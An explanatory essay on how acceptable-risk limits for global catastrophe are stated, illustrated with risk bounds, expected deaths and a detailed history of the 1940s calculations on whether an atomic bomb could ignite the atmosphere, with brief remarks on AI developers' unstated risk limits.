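# Acceptable risk of global catastrophe: the first atomic bomb, particle colliders and AI

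## What an acceptable risk figure states

An acceptable-risk limit for global catastrophe is the highest probability of destroying humanity at which someone holds that an activity may go ahead. The subject dates from the 1940s, when physicists planned unprecedented experiments and some of them asked whether one might run out of control and end life on Earth. They calculated that it would not and went ahead. But physics cannot answer the question of how improbable the end of humanity must be before an experiment may proceed. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) remarked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nobody seemed ever to have examined this question seriously.

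People have faced the question of what risk of global catastrophe is acceptable with the first atomic bomb test, in 1945; with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000; and with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, which started up in 2008. They now face it with artificial intelligence, and AI researchers and company leaders give far higher probabilities of catastrophe than any physicist gave for the bomb test or the colliders.

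### Estimate, bound and limit

Suppose a firm wants to run a new kind of furnace at the edge of a town, and the townspeople fear an explosion that would level the town. The firm's engineers work out that an explosion would require two safety valves to stick during the same firing. Each valve sticks about once in 5,000 firings, independently of the other, so the engineers multiply the two probabilities and get one explosion in 25 million firings. This is a risk estimate, meaning an estimate of how probable the catastrophe is.

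The town council does not trust the engineers' account of how the furnace fails, so it asks for the furnace's record instead. Identical furnaces elsewhere have fired three million times without an explosion. Statisticians apply a rule of thumb to such records called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* sets out for drug trials in which no patient came to harm. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, then with 95 percent confidence the probability of harm in any one trial is at most 3/*n*. If an explosion had probability *p* per firing, the chance of *n* firings in a row without one would be about e^(−*pn*), where e is roughly 2.718. That chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* reaches 3, and any larger *p* would make it lower still. Three million firings without an explosion therefore mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of an explosion is at most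 one in a million per firing. A statement that a probability is no higher than some value is called a risk bound.

Now suppose that a chemist shows that the gas in the furnace cannot ignite. The true probability of an explosion is zero, and "less than one in a million" is still correct. The size of the bound came from the number of firings counted. With 30 million on record, it would have been one in ten million, but the furnaces would have been no safer. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can overstate the frequency of a side effect nobody has observed. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes upper-bound figures for cancer risk from air pollution, and its *AirToxScreen Glossary of Terms* states that the true risk may be lower and is unlikely to be higher. Kent makes a similar point about the colliders,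 that evidence that a disaster has not happened puts a ceiling on its probability and is consistent with a true risk of zero, which is what current physical theory implies.

The reliability of a bound depends on how closely the recorded cases resemble the one being judged. If the town's furnace runs hotter than the three million firings on record, that record is weaker evidence. The bound also depends on the confidence level. A council that required 99 percent confidence instead of 95 would get a weaker bound, about one in 650,000, from the same evidence. Because nobody can run repeated trials of a global catastrophe, physicists looking for a bound have had to count natural events that resemble their experiments. Kent stresses that the resemblance itself rests on theoretical assumptions.

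Estimates have a different weakness when the event can happen only once, because there is no count of destroyed planets to work from, as the engineers had with sticking valves. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) dealt with this by separating two meanings of probability. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they measured by comparison with a lottery. On their account, somebody who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million is exactly as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the single marked coupon from a well-mixed basket of a million. This makes the meaning of the number clear, but it doesn't show whether the person has good grounds for it.

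To decide whether the furnace may run, the council also has to choose an acceptable-risk limit, say one in ten million per firing. The limit depends on what the town stands to gain and who would bear the danger, so it cannot be found by measuring the furnace. The engineers' estimate of one in 25 million meets the limit, but the bound of one in a million from the record does not. A council that relies on the record alone therefore cannot approve the furnace, even though it has learned nothing to suggest that the furnace is dangerous. It could wait for 27 million more uneventful firings or decide to trust the chemist.

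Kent proposes that anyone in the council's position ask whether they would still proceed if they knew that the true risk equaled the bound. If they would not, the bound alone is not enough reassurance, though it may still help to make a case alongside other arguments.

Few people have ever stated how high a risk of killing everyone they would accept. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the American bomb project, reportedly set a limit of three in a million before the 1945 test, and critics of the collider reviews have since proposed far stricter limits. AI developers have tended not to give a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without defining it, and recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

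### Writing very small numbers

Figures for catastrophe have so many zeros that scientists write them as powers of ten. A million is 10⁶, a 1 followed by six zeros, and one in a million is 10⁻⁶, or 0.000001. Lowering the exponent by one divides the number by ten, so one in a billion, 10⁻⁹, is a thousand times smaller than one in a million. A number in front multiplies the power, so 2 × 10⁻⁸ is two in a hundred million, or one in 50 million. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents.

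Scientific notation can make a rough figure look exact. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes its safety limit for rocket launches as 1 × 10⁻⁴. The agency explained in *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) that it kept one significant figure because the underlying calculations are uncertain. A launch with a calculated value of 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ therefore rounds down and passes. For the far smaller probabilities in the collider debates, usually only the exponent is worth arguing about.

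### Expected deaths

A probability by itself leaves out how many people would die. Kent observes that a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is comparable to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which most people take in their stride. But a shark does not kill everyone at once. To bring the scale of the disaster into the figure, risk analysts multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill, and call the product the expected deaths. A probability of one in a billion and a world population of eight billion give

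10⁻⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ = 8 expected deaths.

The expected toll of eight deaths is an average. The experiment will either kill no one or destroy the Earth and kill everyone. If a billion planets like this one all ran the experiment, about one of them would be destroyed, and its eight billion deaths, divided among the billion planets, average eight per planet.

| Probability of killing everyone | In words | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
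|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | one in a hundred | 80 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | one in a million | 8,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | one in a billion | 8 |
| 10⁻¹² | one in a trillion | 0.008 |

If the probability is an upper bound, so is the expected number of deaths. A chance of "less than one in a billion" of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive means fewer than eight expected deaths, and possibly none.

Regulators already write limits in this form. The current American launch rule, the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, caps expected public casualties at 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch, or one casualty on average in 10,000 launches. Until 2016 the FAA allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). It then set a single limit of 100 per million for the three together, partly because the US Air Force, after more than 5,000 launches under the older standard,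 had judged that it could relax its own limit without harming public safety.

Kent argues that for a global catastrophe, the product of probability and deaths is a minimum measure of how bad the risk is. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people has the same average loss as killing eight people for certain. People who are averse to risk prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average, which is why they buy insurance. And the death of eight billion people is at least eight billion times as bad as one death, arguably much more, because nobody would be left and no later generation would be born. On these premises, the gamble is at least as bad as the eight certain deaths. In *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on the reliability of very low risk figures, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) adopt the same minimum and note that it does not depend on risk aversion. On this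 view, anyone who would refuse to let an experiment kill eight bystanders should also refuse a one-in-a-billion risk to everyone.

The premise about risk aversion is the easiest to dispute. Some people would rather take a tiny chance of disaster than accept eight certain deaths, and wanting to save everybody is not obviously foolish. Alvaro de Rújula, who led a CERN panel on collider safety, went further and told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He was right if he meant that the result does not predict how many people will die, because the true risk may be zero. But that would not answer Kent, who uses the multiplication to ask whether the bound would be reassuring on its own.

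Kaplan and Garrick rejected the product for another reason. They thought defining risk as probability times consequence was misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely mishap. A pollutant that gave each person on Earth a separate one-in-a-million chance of death would kill about 8,000 people, and humanity would survive. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once also gives about 8,000 expected deaths. Kaplan and Garrick held that a single number is not enough to convey a risk, and wanted analysts to report the scenario, its probability and its consequence side by side. Kent could accept most of this, because he claimed only that the product sets a lower bound.

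Philosophers have a more basic worry about stakes that can grow without limit. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposed that future civilization might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. When multiplied by that number, a reduction in the risk of extinction of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point outweighs saving a billion people alive today. Tarsney notes that even committed utilitarians may balk at this, and proposes a different rule for choosing under uncertainty. Some of the strictest proposed limits on risk depend on counting everyone who might ever live. The objection is serious for those limits, but much weaker for limits that count only the eight billion people now living.

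### Per run, per year, per lifetime

The council's limit for the furnace was a risk of one in ten million per firing. At a thousand firings a day, or 365,000 a year, that limit allows a yearly risk of about 3.7 percent, which few towns would knowingly accept. A risk figure is therefore incomplete without a unit of exposure, such as per firing or per year, and figures with different units can't be compared until they are converted to the same one.

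A small lifetime risk can be converted to an annual one by dividing it by the number of years in a life. The glossary to the EPA's National Air Toxics Assessment (*NATA*) assumes 70 years, and warns readers to convert before comparing its lifetime cancer risks with annual ones. On that assumption, a lifetime risk of one in a million is one in 70 million per year. The difference is easy to overlook because "one in a million" appears in many rules. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) lists it among the thresholds American regulators use for pollution and for carcinogens in food. At contaminated sites, the EPA accepts lifetime risks of death between one in 10,000 and one in a million for the most exposed individuals. The launch rule also limits the risk to any individual member of the public to one in a million, but that limit applies to each launch.

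Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years approximates the total risk only while that total is small. If the risk is 10 percent a year, the chance of escaping disaster for ten years is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance of disaster is therefore about 65 percent, not the 100 percent that multiplying 10 percent by ten would give.

One well-known bound on the probability that the RHIC collider would destroy the Earth appears as 2 × 10⁻⁸ in Kent's paper and as 2 × 10⁻⁹ in that of Ord and colleagues. The two figures agree, because Kent's covers the collider's planned ten-year run and the other covers a single year. The physicists who derived the bound, including de Rújula, mistakenly wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that time, a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year adds up to 1, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed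 1. As Kent pointed out, the bound was therefore consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that period.

Converting also assumes that each year or run adds the same amount of risk. That may be reasonable for a collider repeating the same collisions. A single bomb test lasts only moments and has no yearly rate, so to compare its risk with an annual figure, somebody has to decide how many such risks people will take. A one-in-a-million risk taken once a year for a century adds up to about one in 10,000.

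## The calculation on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. Light nuclei release energy by fusing, but their positive charges repel one another, so they fuse only when great heat drives them together. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) traces Edward Teller's long pursuit of the hydrogen bomb to this suggestion. Within a year Teller was also asking whether the same heat could start fusion in the air.

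### The question at Berkeley in 1942

Teller raised the question in the summer of 1942 at Berkeley, California, where J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a few theorists to think about bombs. The group included Emil Konopinski, who later did the most detailed calculation, and Hans Bethe, an authority on the fusion reactions that power the stars. In a 1991 interview, whose transcript Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Teller came into the office one day and asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, which releases a lot of energy. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse as well, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

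Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton drove him to a holiday home on a lake in Michigan, where they could talk in secret. Compton later recalled that they discussed the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men decided they needed further experiments to be sure no runaway reaction would occur.

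Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to overcome their mutual repulsion, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, the result quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned. Compton never saw the calculation. Bethe thought this was why Compton kept worrying and later told an interviewer about a risk of just under three in a million, a figure Bethe rejected.

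The question came up in Germany too. In his memoir, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue out of control. According to the memoir, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Heisenberg gave no final answer and Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect.

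### What came before the test

Popular accounts disagree about when the careful calculation took place. *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* says that Teller and Konopinski announced their findings six months before the first bomb test, in a report titled "Ignition of the Atmosphere With Nuclear Bombs". Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, says that physicists investigated the matter in 1946, which could leave a reader thinking that the test came first. The report, numbered LA-602, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test of July 16, 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote it at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the bomb.

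Bethe told Horgan that Teller put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, that Konopinski's calculations were much better than Bethe's own, and that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller reportedly wrote a report on the subject in 1943, which remains unpublished. Bethe's estimate and at least some of Konopinski's calculations therefore came before Trinity, but the argument that people now read dates from 1946. It is unclear how closely the wartime reasoning matched it.

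Teller was less confident than Bethe, and wrote much closer to the event. In October 1945 he told Fermi in a letter that there was not "the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that he thought the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so it suited him to make the earlier uncertainty look larger. But Bethe was looking back after 46 years and was tired of hearing the story.

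At the test, people treated the idea mainly as a joke. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw a much longer flash than he had expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe worried instead that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

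A more alarming version of the story still circulates. In 2026 an OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and chose to run the test anyway. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it entirely false that the physicists went ahead unsure whether everyone would die. This matches Bethe's recollection, but Teller's letter suggests that the physicists had weaker evidence for their confidence in 1945 than the essay implies.

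### Bethe's public argument

LA-602 stayed secret until 1979. The public first got a detailed answer from Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. The US Navy was then preparing to test atomic bombs at sea, and people feared that the bombs could ignite the ocean as well as the air.

Bethe's main point was that bombs do not make their surroundings hot enough to ignite them. A bomb contains far more inert material than nuclear fuel, including its firing mechanism and the reflector around the core, and this material absorbs heat. The surrounding air or water therefore reaches only about a million degrees. Fusion is slow even at the center of the Sun, which was then estimated to be about 20 million degrees. Carbon nuclei there would take several million years, or about 10¹⁴ seconds, to react with the hydrogen around them, and Bethe put the reaction at least a factor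 of 10¹⁴ away from an explosion. He thought that the fusion of ordinary hydrogen nuclei with each other was probably the most likely reaction at a million degrees, but even at the Sun's temperature it would take billions of years.

Many scientists had written to ask him why the stars burn if the sea cannot. He answered that a star traps its radiation. Energy leaks out of the Sun very slowly because the temperature falls gradually over an enormous distance. A bomb heats a small volume surrounded by cold water, so the heat radiates away almost at once.

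Bethe also considered whether the theory could be wrong. The particles would have lower energies than those physicists routinely used in laboratories, so he was extrapolating downward, where quantum theory had a good record. The most serious danger he saw was a resonance, a particular energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. He assumed the strongest resonance possible and still found the reaction too weak by many powers of ten. As a separate check, he considered the stars, which contain the same elements as air and water. If those elements reacted readily at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, the stars would already have consumed them or would be giving off far more energy. He acknowledged that this argument relied on a theory of how hot stars are inside, and treated it only as supporting evidence. Half a century later, physicists defending the colliders would also cite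 natural processes that had not caused a catastrophe.

He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins" and that future ones probably would be too, but he called a detailed new study "absolutely essential" before any improved bomb was tested.

The Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, raised an objection that same month that did not depend on the physics. He conceded that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He feared a public reaction against science if the scientists appeared careless. General Leslie Groves, the bomb project's military commander, received a copy of the letter, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

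### The energy balance in LA-602

Bethe had shown that bombs leave the air too cool to burn. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked the harder question of whether there was any temperature at which air, once heated, would keep burning.

For the burning to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The paper calculates both rates and divides the loss by the gain to get a "safety factor". If this factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out, but if it is below 1, the reaction could sustain itself.

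They began with the energy gained from fusion. The reaction "most to be feared" was the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, because nitrogen is plentiful and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen, the other main component of air. The reaction rate depends on the cross-section, the effective target area one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for two nitrogen nuclei. They wrote that in such cases "the policy should be adopted of exaggerating the dangers", so they assumed that the nuclei fuse whenever they touch. Based on the size of the nuclei, this assumption gave a cross-section of about 2 barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters).

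They also exaggerated the energy of each reaction. They assumed that every fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the yield when the products are magnesium and a fast helium nucleus, or alpha particle. The nuclei can also fuse in other ways, some of which release less energy. At first, they assumed too that all this energy stays where the reaction produces it.

The average gain for each nitrogen nucleus is then

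gain = ½ × *N* × *σ* × *v* × 17.7 MeV,

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimeter of air (4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross-section and *v* is the average speed at which the nuclei approach one another. The half is there because two nuclei share each reaction. Physicists often give very high temperatures in MeV too, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees. At 10 MeV the nuclei approach each other at about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimeters per second, and the gain comes to about 1.3 MeV per nucleus every millionth of a second.

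The energy losses come from electrons. At these temperatures the atoms have broken up into nuclei and loose electrons, and the hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons by colliding with them. An electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays, a process called *bremsstrahlung*, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The calculation derived the rate of loss from the electron temperature at which electrons receive energy from the nuclei as fast as they radiate it.

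At low temperatures few nuclei hit each other hard enough to fuse, and the energy losses are thousands of times greater than the gains. As the air gets hotter, more collisions succeed and the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, falls to a minimum of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. At that temperature the electrons radiate roughly 2.1 MeV for every 1.3 MeV that fusion supplies. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls this fall in the safety factor the "only disquieting feature" of the results.

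They also checked other reactions. Hydrogen could matter if a bomb raised clouds of steam over the ocean, but they expected hydrogen nuclei to present a smaller target to nitrogen, about 1 barn at most. The isotope nitrogen-15 makes up less than half a percent of natural nitrogen. Neutrons and alpha particles released by fusion could strike other nitrogen nuclei, but experiments had found peak cross-sections of only about an eighth of a barn for these reactions.

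### Heating enough air

*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* calls the factor of 1.6 "quite a close call". It would be a close call if a bomb could heat the air to 10 MeV, but that is more than 100 billion degrees, about 100,000 times hotter than the air around the bombs that Bethe described.

The hot region would also have to be large. An alpha particle from nitrogen fusion travels about 57 meters through air before it stops, so most of the alpha particles would escape from a much smaller ball of hot air with their energy. A sphere with a radius of 57 meters holds about a thousand tonnes of air, and heating its nuclei to 10 MeV would take about 10²⁰ joules, over a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion. A bomb would have to fission about 1.5 million kilograms of fuel and put all the energy into the air. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs"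 estimates that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, since the rest turns into radiation. Trinity, which fissioned about one kilogram, was therefore too weak by a factor of about 100 million.

The reaction that Bethe remembered Teller proposing, in which nitrogen turns into oxygen and carbon, needs a smaller sphere of air. Oxygen and carbon nuclei carry more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a radius of 7 meters would be enough. That sphere would contain about 540 times less air, which reduces the energy needed to a little over 2,000 Trinity explosions, or about 45 megatons of TNT. The Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton hydrogen bomb in 1961, so a shortage of energy alone does not rule out ignition by bombs of that size. A hydrogen bomb might also pass more of its energy to the air. But the oxygen and carbon reaction releases less energy,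 which raises the safety factor. Bethe's point about inert material also still applies, because the sphere would hold under two tonnes of air, and a bomb that powerful weighs many times more and would have to heat itself as well.

Another effect limits the burning, however large the bomb is. In a small fireball, the X-rays escape. In a larger one, they gain energy by colliding with hot electrons on the way out, a form of Compton scattering. This cools the electrons, which then draw still more heat from the nuclei. According to the LessWrong essay's reading, this could add up to 340 percent to the safety margin, depending on the temperature. The authors estimated that the effect would become important once the burning had spread about a hundred meters, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

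Wiescher and Langanke quote the report's abstract as saying that dangerous temperatures are out of reach "unless" someone uses far larger bombs, and conclude that a potential danger remained. But the next sentence of the abstract, which Inside Science also quotes, says that even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters, Compton scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

### No probability, and an uneasy ending

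LA-602 gives neither a probability that the atmosphere would ignite nor an upper bound on that probability. The safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio between two rates of energy flow. Turning it into a risk estimate would require estimating how likely the inputs were to be wrong and by how much, which LA-602 does not attempt. It argues instead from worst cases, reasoning that if the reaction fails even when every doubtful quantity takes its most dangerous plausible value, then it will fail in reality. Such an argument can be very strong, but it leaves open the possibility of an oversight.

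In "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated how Compton scattering would stop the burning, which they treated as a simple flat front moving through the air. They acknowledged that this left a "distant probability" that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. (Some modern transcriptions have "distant possibility".) They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might be catastrophic worldwide, because of the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination.

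"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to propagate, and that unlimited propagation was even less likely. It also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The LessWrong essay summarizes the finding as a probability of zero "with reasonable certainty". Bethe would have agreed with that summary, but the paper was more cautious. The project's official history, which was also secret, went further than the paper, stating that "science and common sense" assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. It still allowed a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth by some means not yet known.

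### How the inputs have held up

The experiments that Teller and his colleagues wanted were done within a few years. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure, among other things, how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. One of the experimenters, Alexander Zucker, later recalled that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the numbers mattered. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* cites a later measurement, from 1976, and concludes that the cross-section probably never exceeds 1 barn. The 1976 experiment covered low energies, so this conclusion is partly an inference. If it is right, the gains in the report were at least double the true values, and the lowest safety factor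 is at least 3.2.

A LessWrong commenter claimed, from memory of a university tutorial, that cross-sections Bethe probably used in his wartime calculation were too high by a factor of a thousand, although physicists at the time had put the error below 30 percent. By this account, the mistake was harmless, but an equal mistake in the other direction would have made the test unacceptably risky. The commenter had no citation and told readers to give the claim roughly zero credence.

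The claim does not fit LA-602, which had no measured cross-section for nitrogen fusion and therefore no 30 percent error bar. It estimated the cross-section from the size of the nucleus instead, and later work suggests that this was too high by a factor of about two at the energies where the margin was thin. At the much lower energies of a real fireball, the true cross-section is minute compared with 2 barns, but LA-602 includes a second calculation that accounts for this steep fall. Bethe's 1942 estimate may have used other figures, but the claim is hard to check in his case because he described only the estimate's conclusion to Horgan.

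If the true cross-section had been a thousand times larger than the report assumed, nitrogen nuclei would have had to react at about 30 times the distance at which they touch, which is very hard to believe because nuclear forces have such a short range. The safety factor at 10 MeV would then have fallen far below 1, and air could have burned at lower temperatures too. But the bomb would still have had to heat a large sphere of air. If the temperature needed had dropped a hundredfold, the energy needed would have dropped at most a hundredfold, and Trinity would still have been about a million times too weak. The commenter is right that an error of this size would have invalidated the energy balance argument, but it would not have made the 1945 test dangerous.

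The three authors went through the nuclear reactions that a bomb might set off in air, but they missed one that measurably changed the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and that by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. The omission made no difference to the question of ignition.

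Later studies of ignition reached the same conclusion. According to Inside Science, after a public scare in 1975, Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, reported to the Department of Energy that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown fusion chain reactions in the air or sea to be "completely impossible". In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a general analysis, which found that the oceans could sustain such a reaction only if they contained about twenty times more deuterium than they do. Even then, starting the reaction would take an explosion of 20 million megatons.

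### Castle Bravo

Weapons physicists were not always right about which nuclei would react. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. According to Nielsen, its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and thought lithium-7 would do almost nothing, but it produced tritium too. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed. Nielsen is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium rather than in the nitrogen calculation.

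The Bravo designers wanted to know what the bomb would probably do, so they used their best judgment of each reaction, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know the worst that could happen in the air. If the Bravo designers had also exaggerated every danger, they would have counted the lithium-7 as fuel and prepared for a much larger explosion. But that policy works only if someone recognizes that a quantity is uncertain, and the designers seem to have had no doubts about lithium-7.

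Bravo's yield was two and a half times the prediction. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy from nitrogen fusion by the same factor, the margin of 1.6 would have disappeared, but the 1945 bomb would still have been tens of millions of times too weak to ignite the air.

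## The reported limit of three in a million

Arthur Compton's limit comes from a single magazine article, "The bomb – the end of the world?" by Pearl Buck, published on March 8, 1959, in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck, a novelist who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature, reported a conversation with Compton about Oppenheimer's wartime visit to him. The fear of ignition had already been reported by then, but Buck added the figure of three in a million.

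Near the end of the article, in a paragraph that Inside Science reprints, she wrote that Compton would not proceed with the project if calculation proved that the chances of vaporizing the Earth were more than "approximately three in one million". According to her, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", so the project continued.

Buck claimed both that Compton had an acceptable-risk limit of about three in a million and that somebody produced a risk estimate a little below it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, Compton might have had a limit in mind but never received an estimate to compare with it.

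Buck quoted much of what Compton told her, but she gave the limit and the estimate in her own words, without saying who did the calculation or when. Taken literally, the limit would have stopped the project only if someone proved that the risk was too high, so an inconclusive calculation would have let the work continue.

The estimate is hard to believe. A calculated probability just under a limit that Compton had chosen beforehand would be quite a coincidence. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure, and LA-602 contains no probability.

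### Dudley and Bethe

Kent knew of no controversy caused by the article. In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, cited Buck's figure in "The Ultimate Catastrophe," published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley described a runaway reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. He wanted somebody to redo the calculations on a modern computer.

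Bethe replied in the same journal that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He wrote that there had never been a probability of slightly less than three in a million: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." If Bethe was right about the physics, his reply refutes the estimate but not the report of a limit, since a person can decide how much risk to accept and later learn that there is none.

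Bethe had sounded more guarded soon after the war. Time magazine quoted him telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the atmosphere or the sea. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) includes a comment by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, who suspected that the exchange with Dudley had left Bethe sick of the subject and inclined to play down the worries of 1945. Wellerstein added that Teller had asked for a new calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. A group under the physicist Gregory Breit improved on the method of LA-602 and reached essentially the same conclusion.

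Within weeks, Livermore ran the computer calculation Dudley wanted, but the letter describing it was classified. In that letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) reported his staff's work to the Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy. They simulated a 375-megaton explosion from a bomb far lighter for its power than they thought anyone could build, and assumed that nitrogen nuclei were five times easier to hit than their size implies. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. For the ocean, they simulated a 500-megaton explosion in water with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium. The fusion that followed the first flash of heat added 0.006 percent. Like Bethe, Batzel gave no probability.

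Dudley conceded some points to his critics, then suggested that the ordinary hydrogen in seawater might burn instead. The *Bulletin*'s editor then ended the correspondence, joking that another answer from Bethe might set off "a chain reaction which we could probably not contain".

### Whether Compton said it

In April 2000, Kent tried to find out where the figure had come from and reached Bethe through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe thought the analysis in LA-602 was definitive and did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

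This differs from what Bethe had written in the 1970s. If Buck misunderstood Compton, Compton may never have named such a limit, but if Compton invented the number, Buck reported him correctly. Bethe was an excellent witness on the physics, but he had no special knowledge of the interview, and when Horgan asked him about it in 1991, he dated it more than ten years too early.

Kent concluded that Compton probably did say it. As far as Kent knew, Compton never tried to correct Buck's account, which would have been easy if she had misreported him. Kent reasoned that if the statement did not reflect Compton's views, he would surely have wanted to defend himself against the charge of gambling with the future of humanity.

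Compton's silence supports that inference only weakly. It would be strong evidence if the article had caused an uproar, but there was no controversy, so Compton had no charge to answer. He died in March 1962, three years after the article appeared and long before Dudley revived the figure. He may also have complained in a private letter that Kent never saw.

Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest*, came out in 1956, three years before the interview. Philip Ball writes in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, which made him wonder how much of the interview took place. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reproduces the memoir's passage about Oppenheimer's visit. In it, Compton calls ignition "the ultimate catastrophe" and continues, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run a chance" of ending mankind. Buck's version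 is the same except for a word or two.

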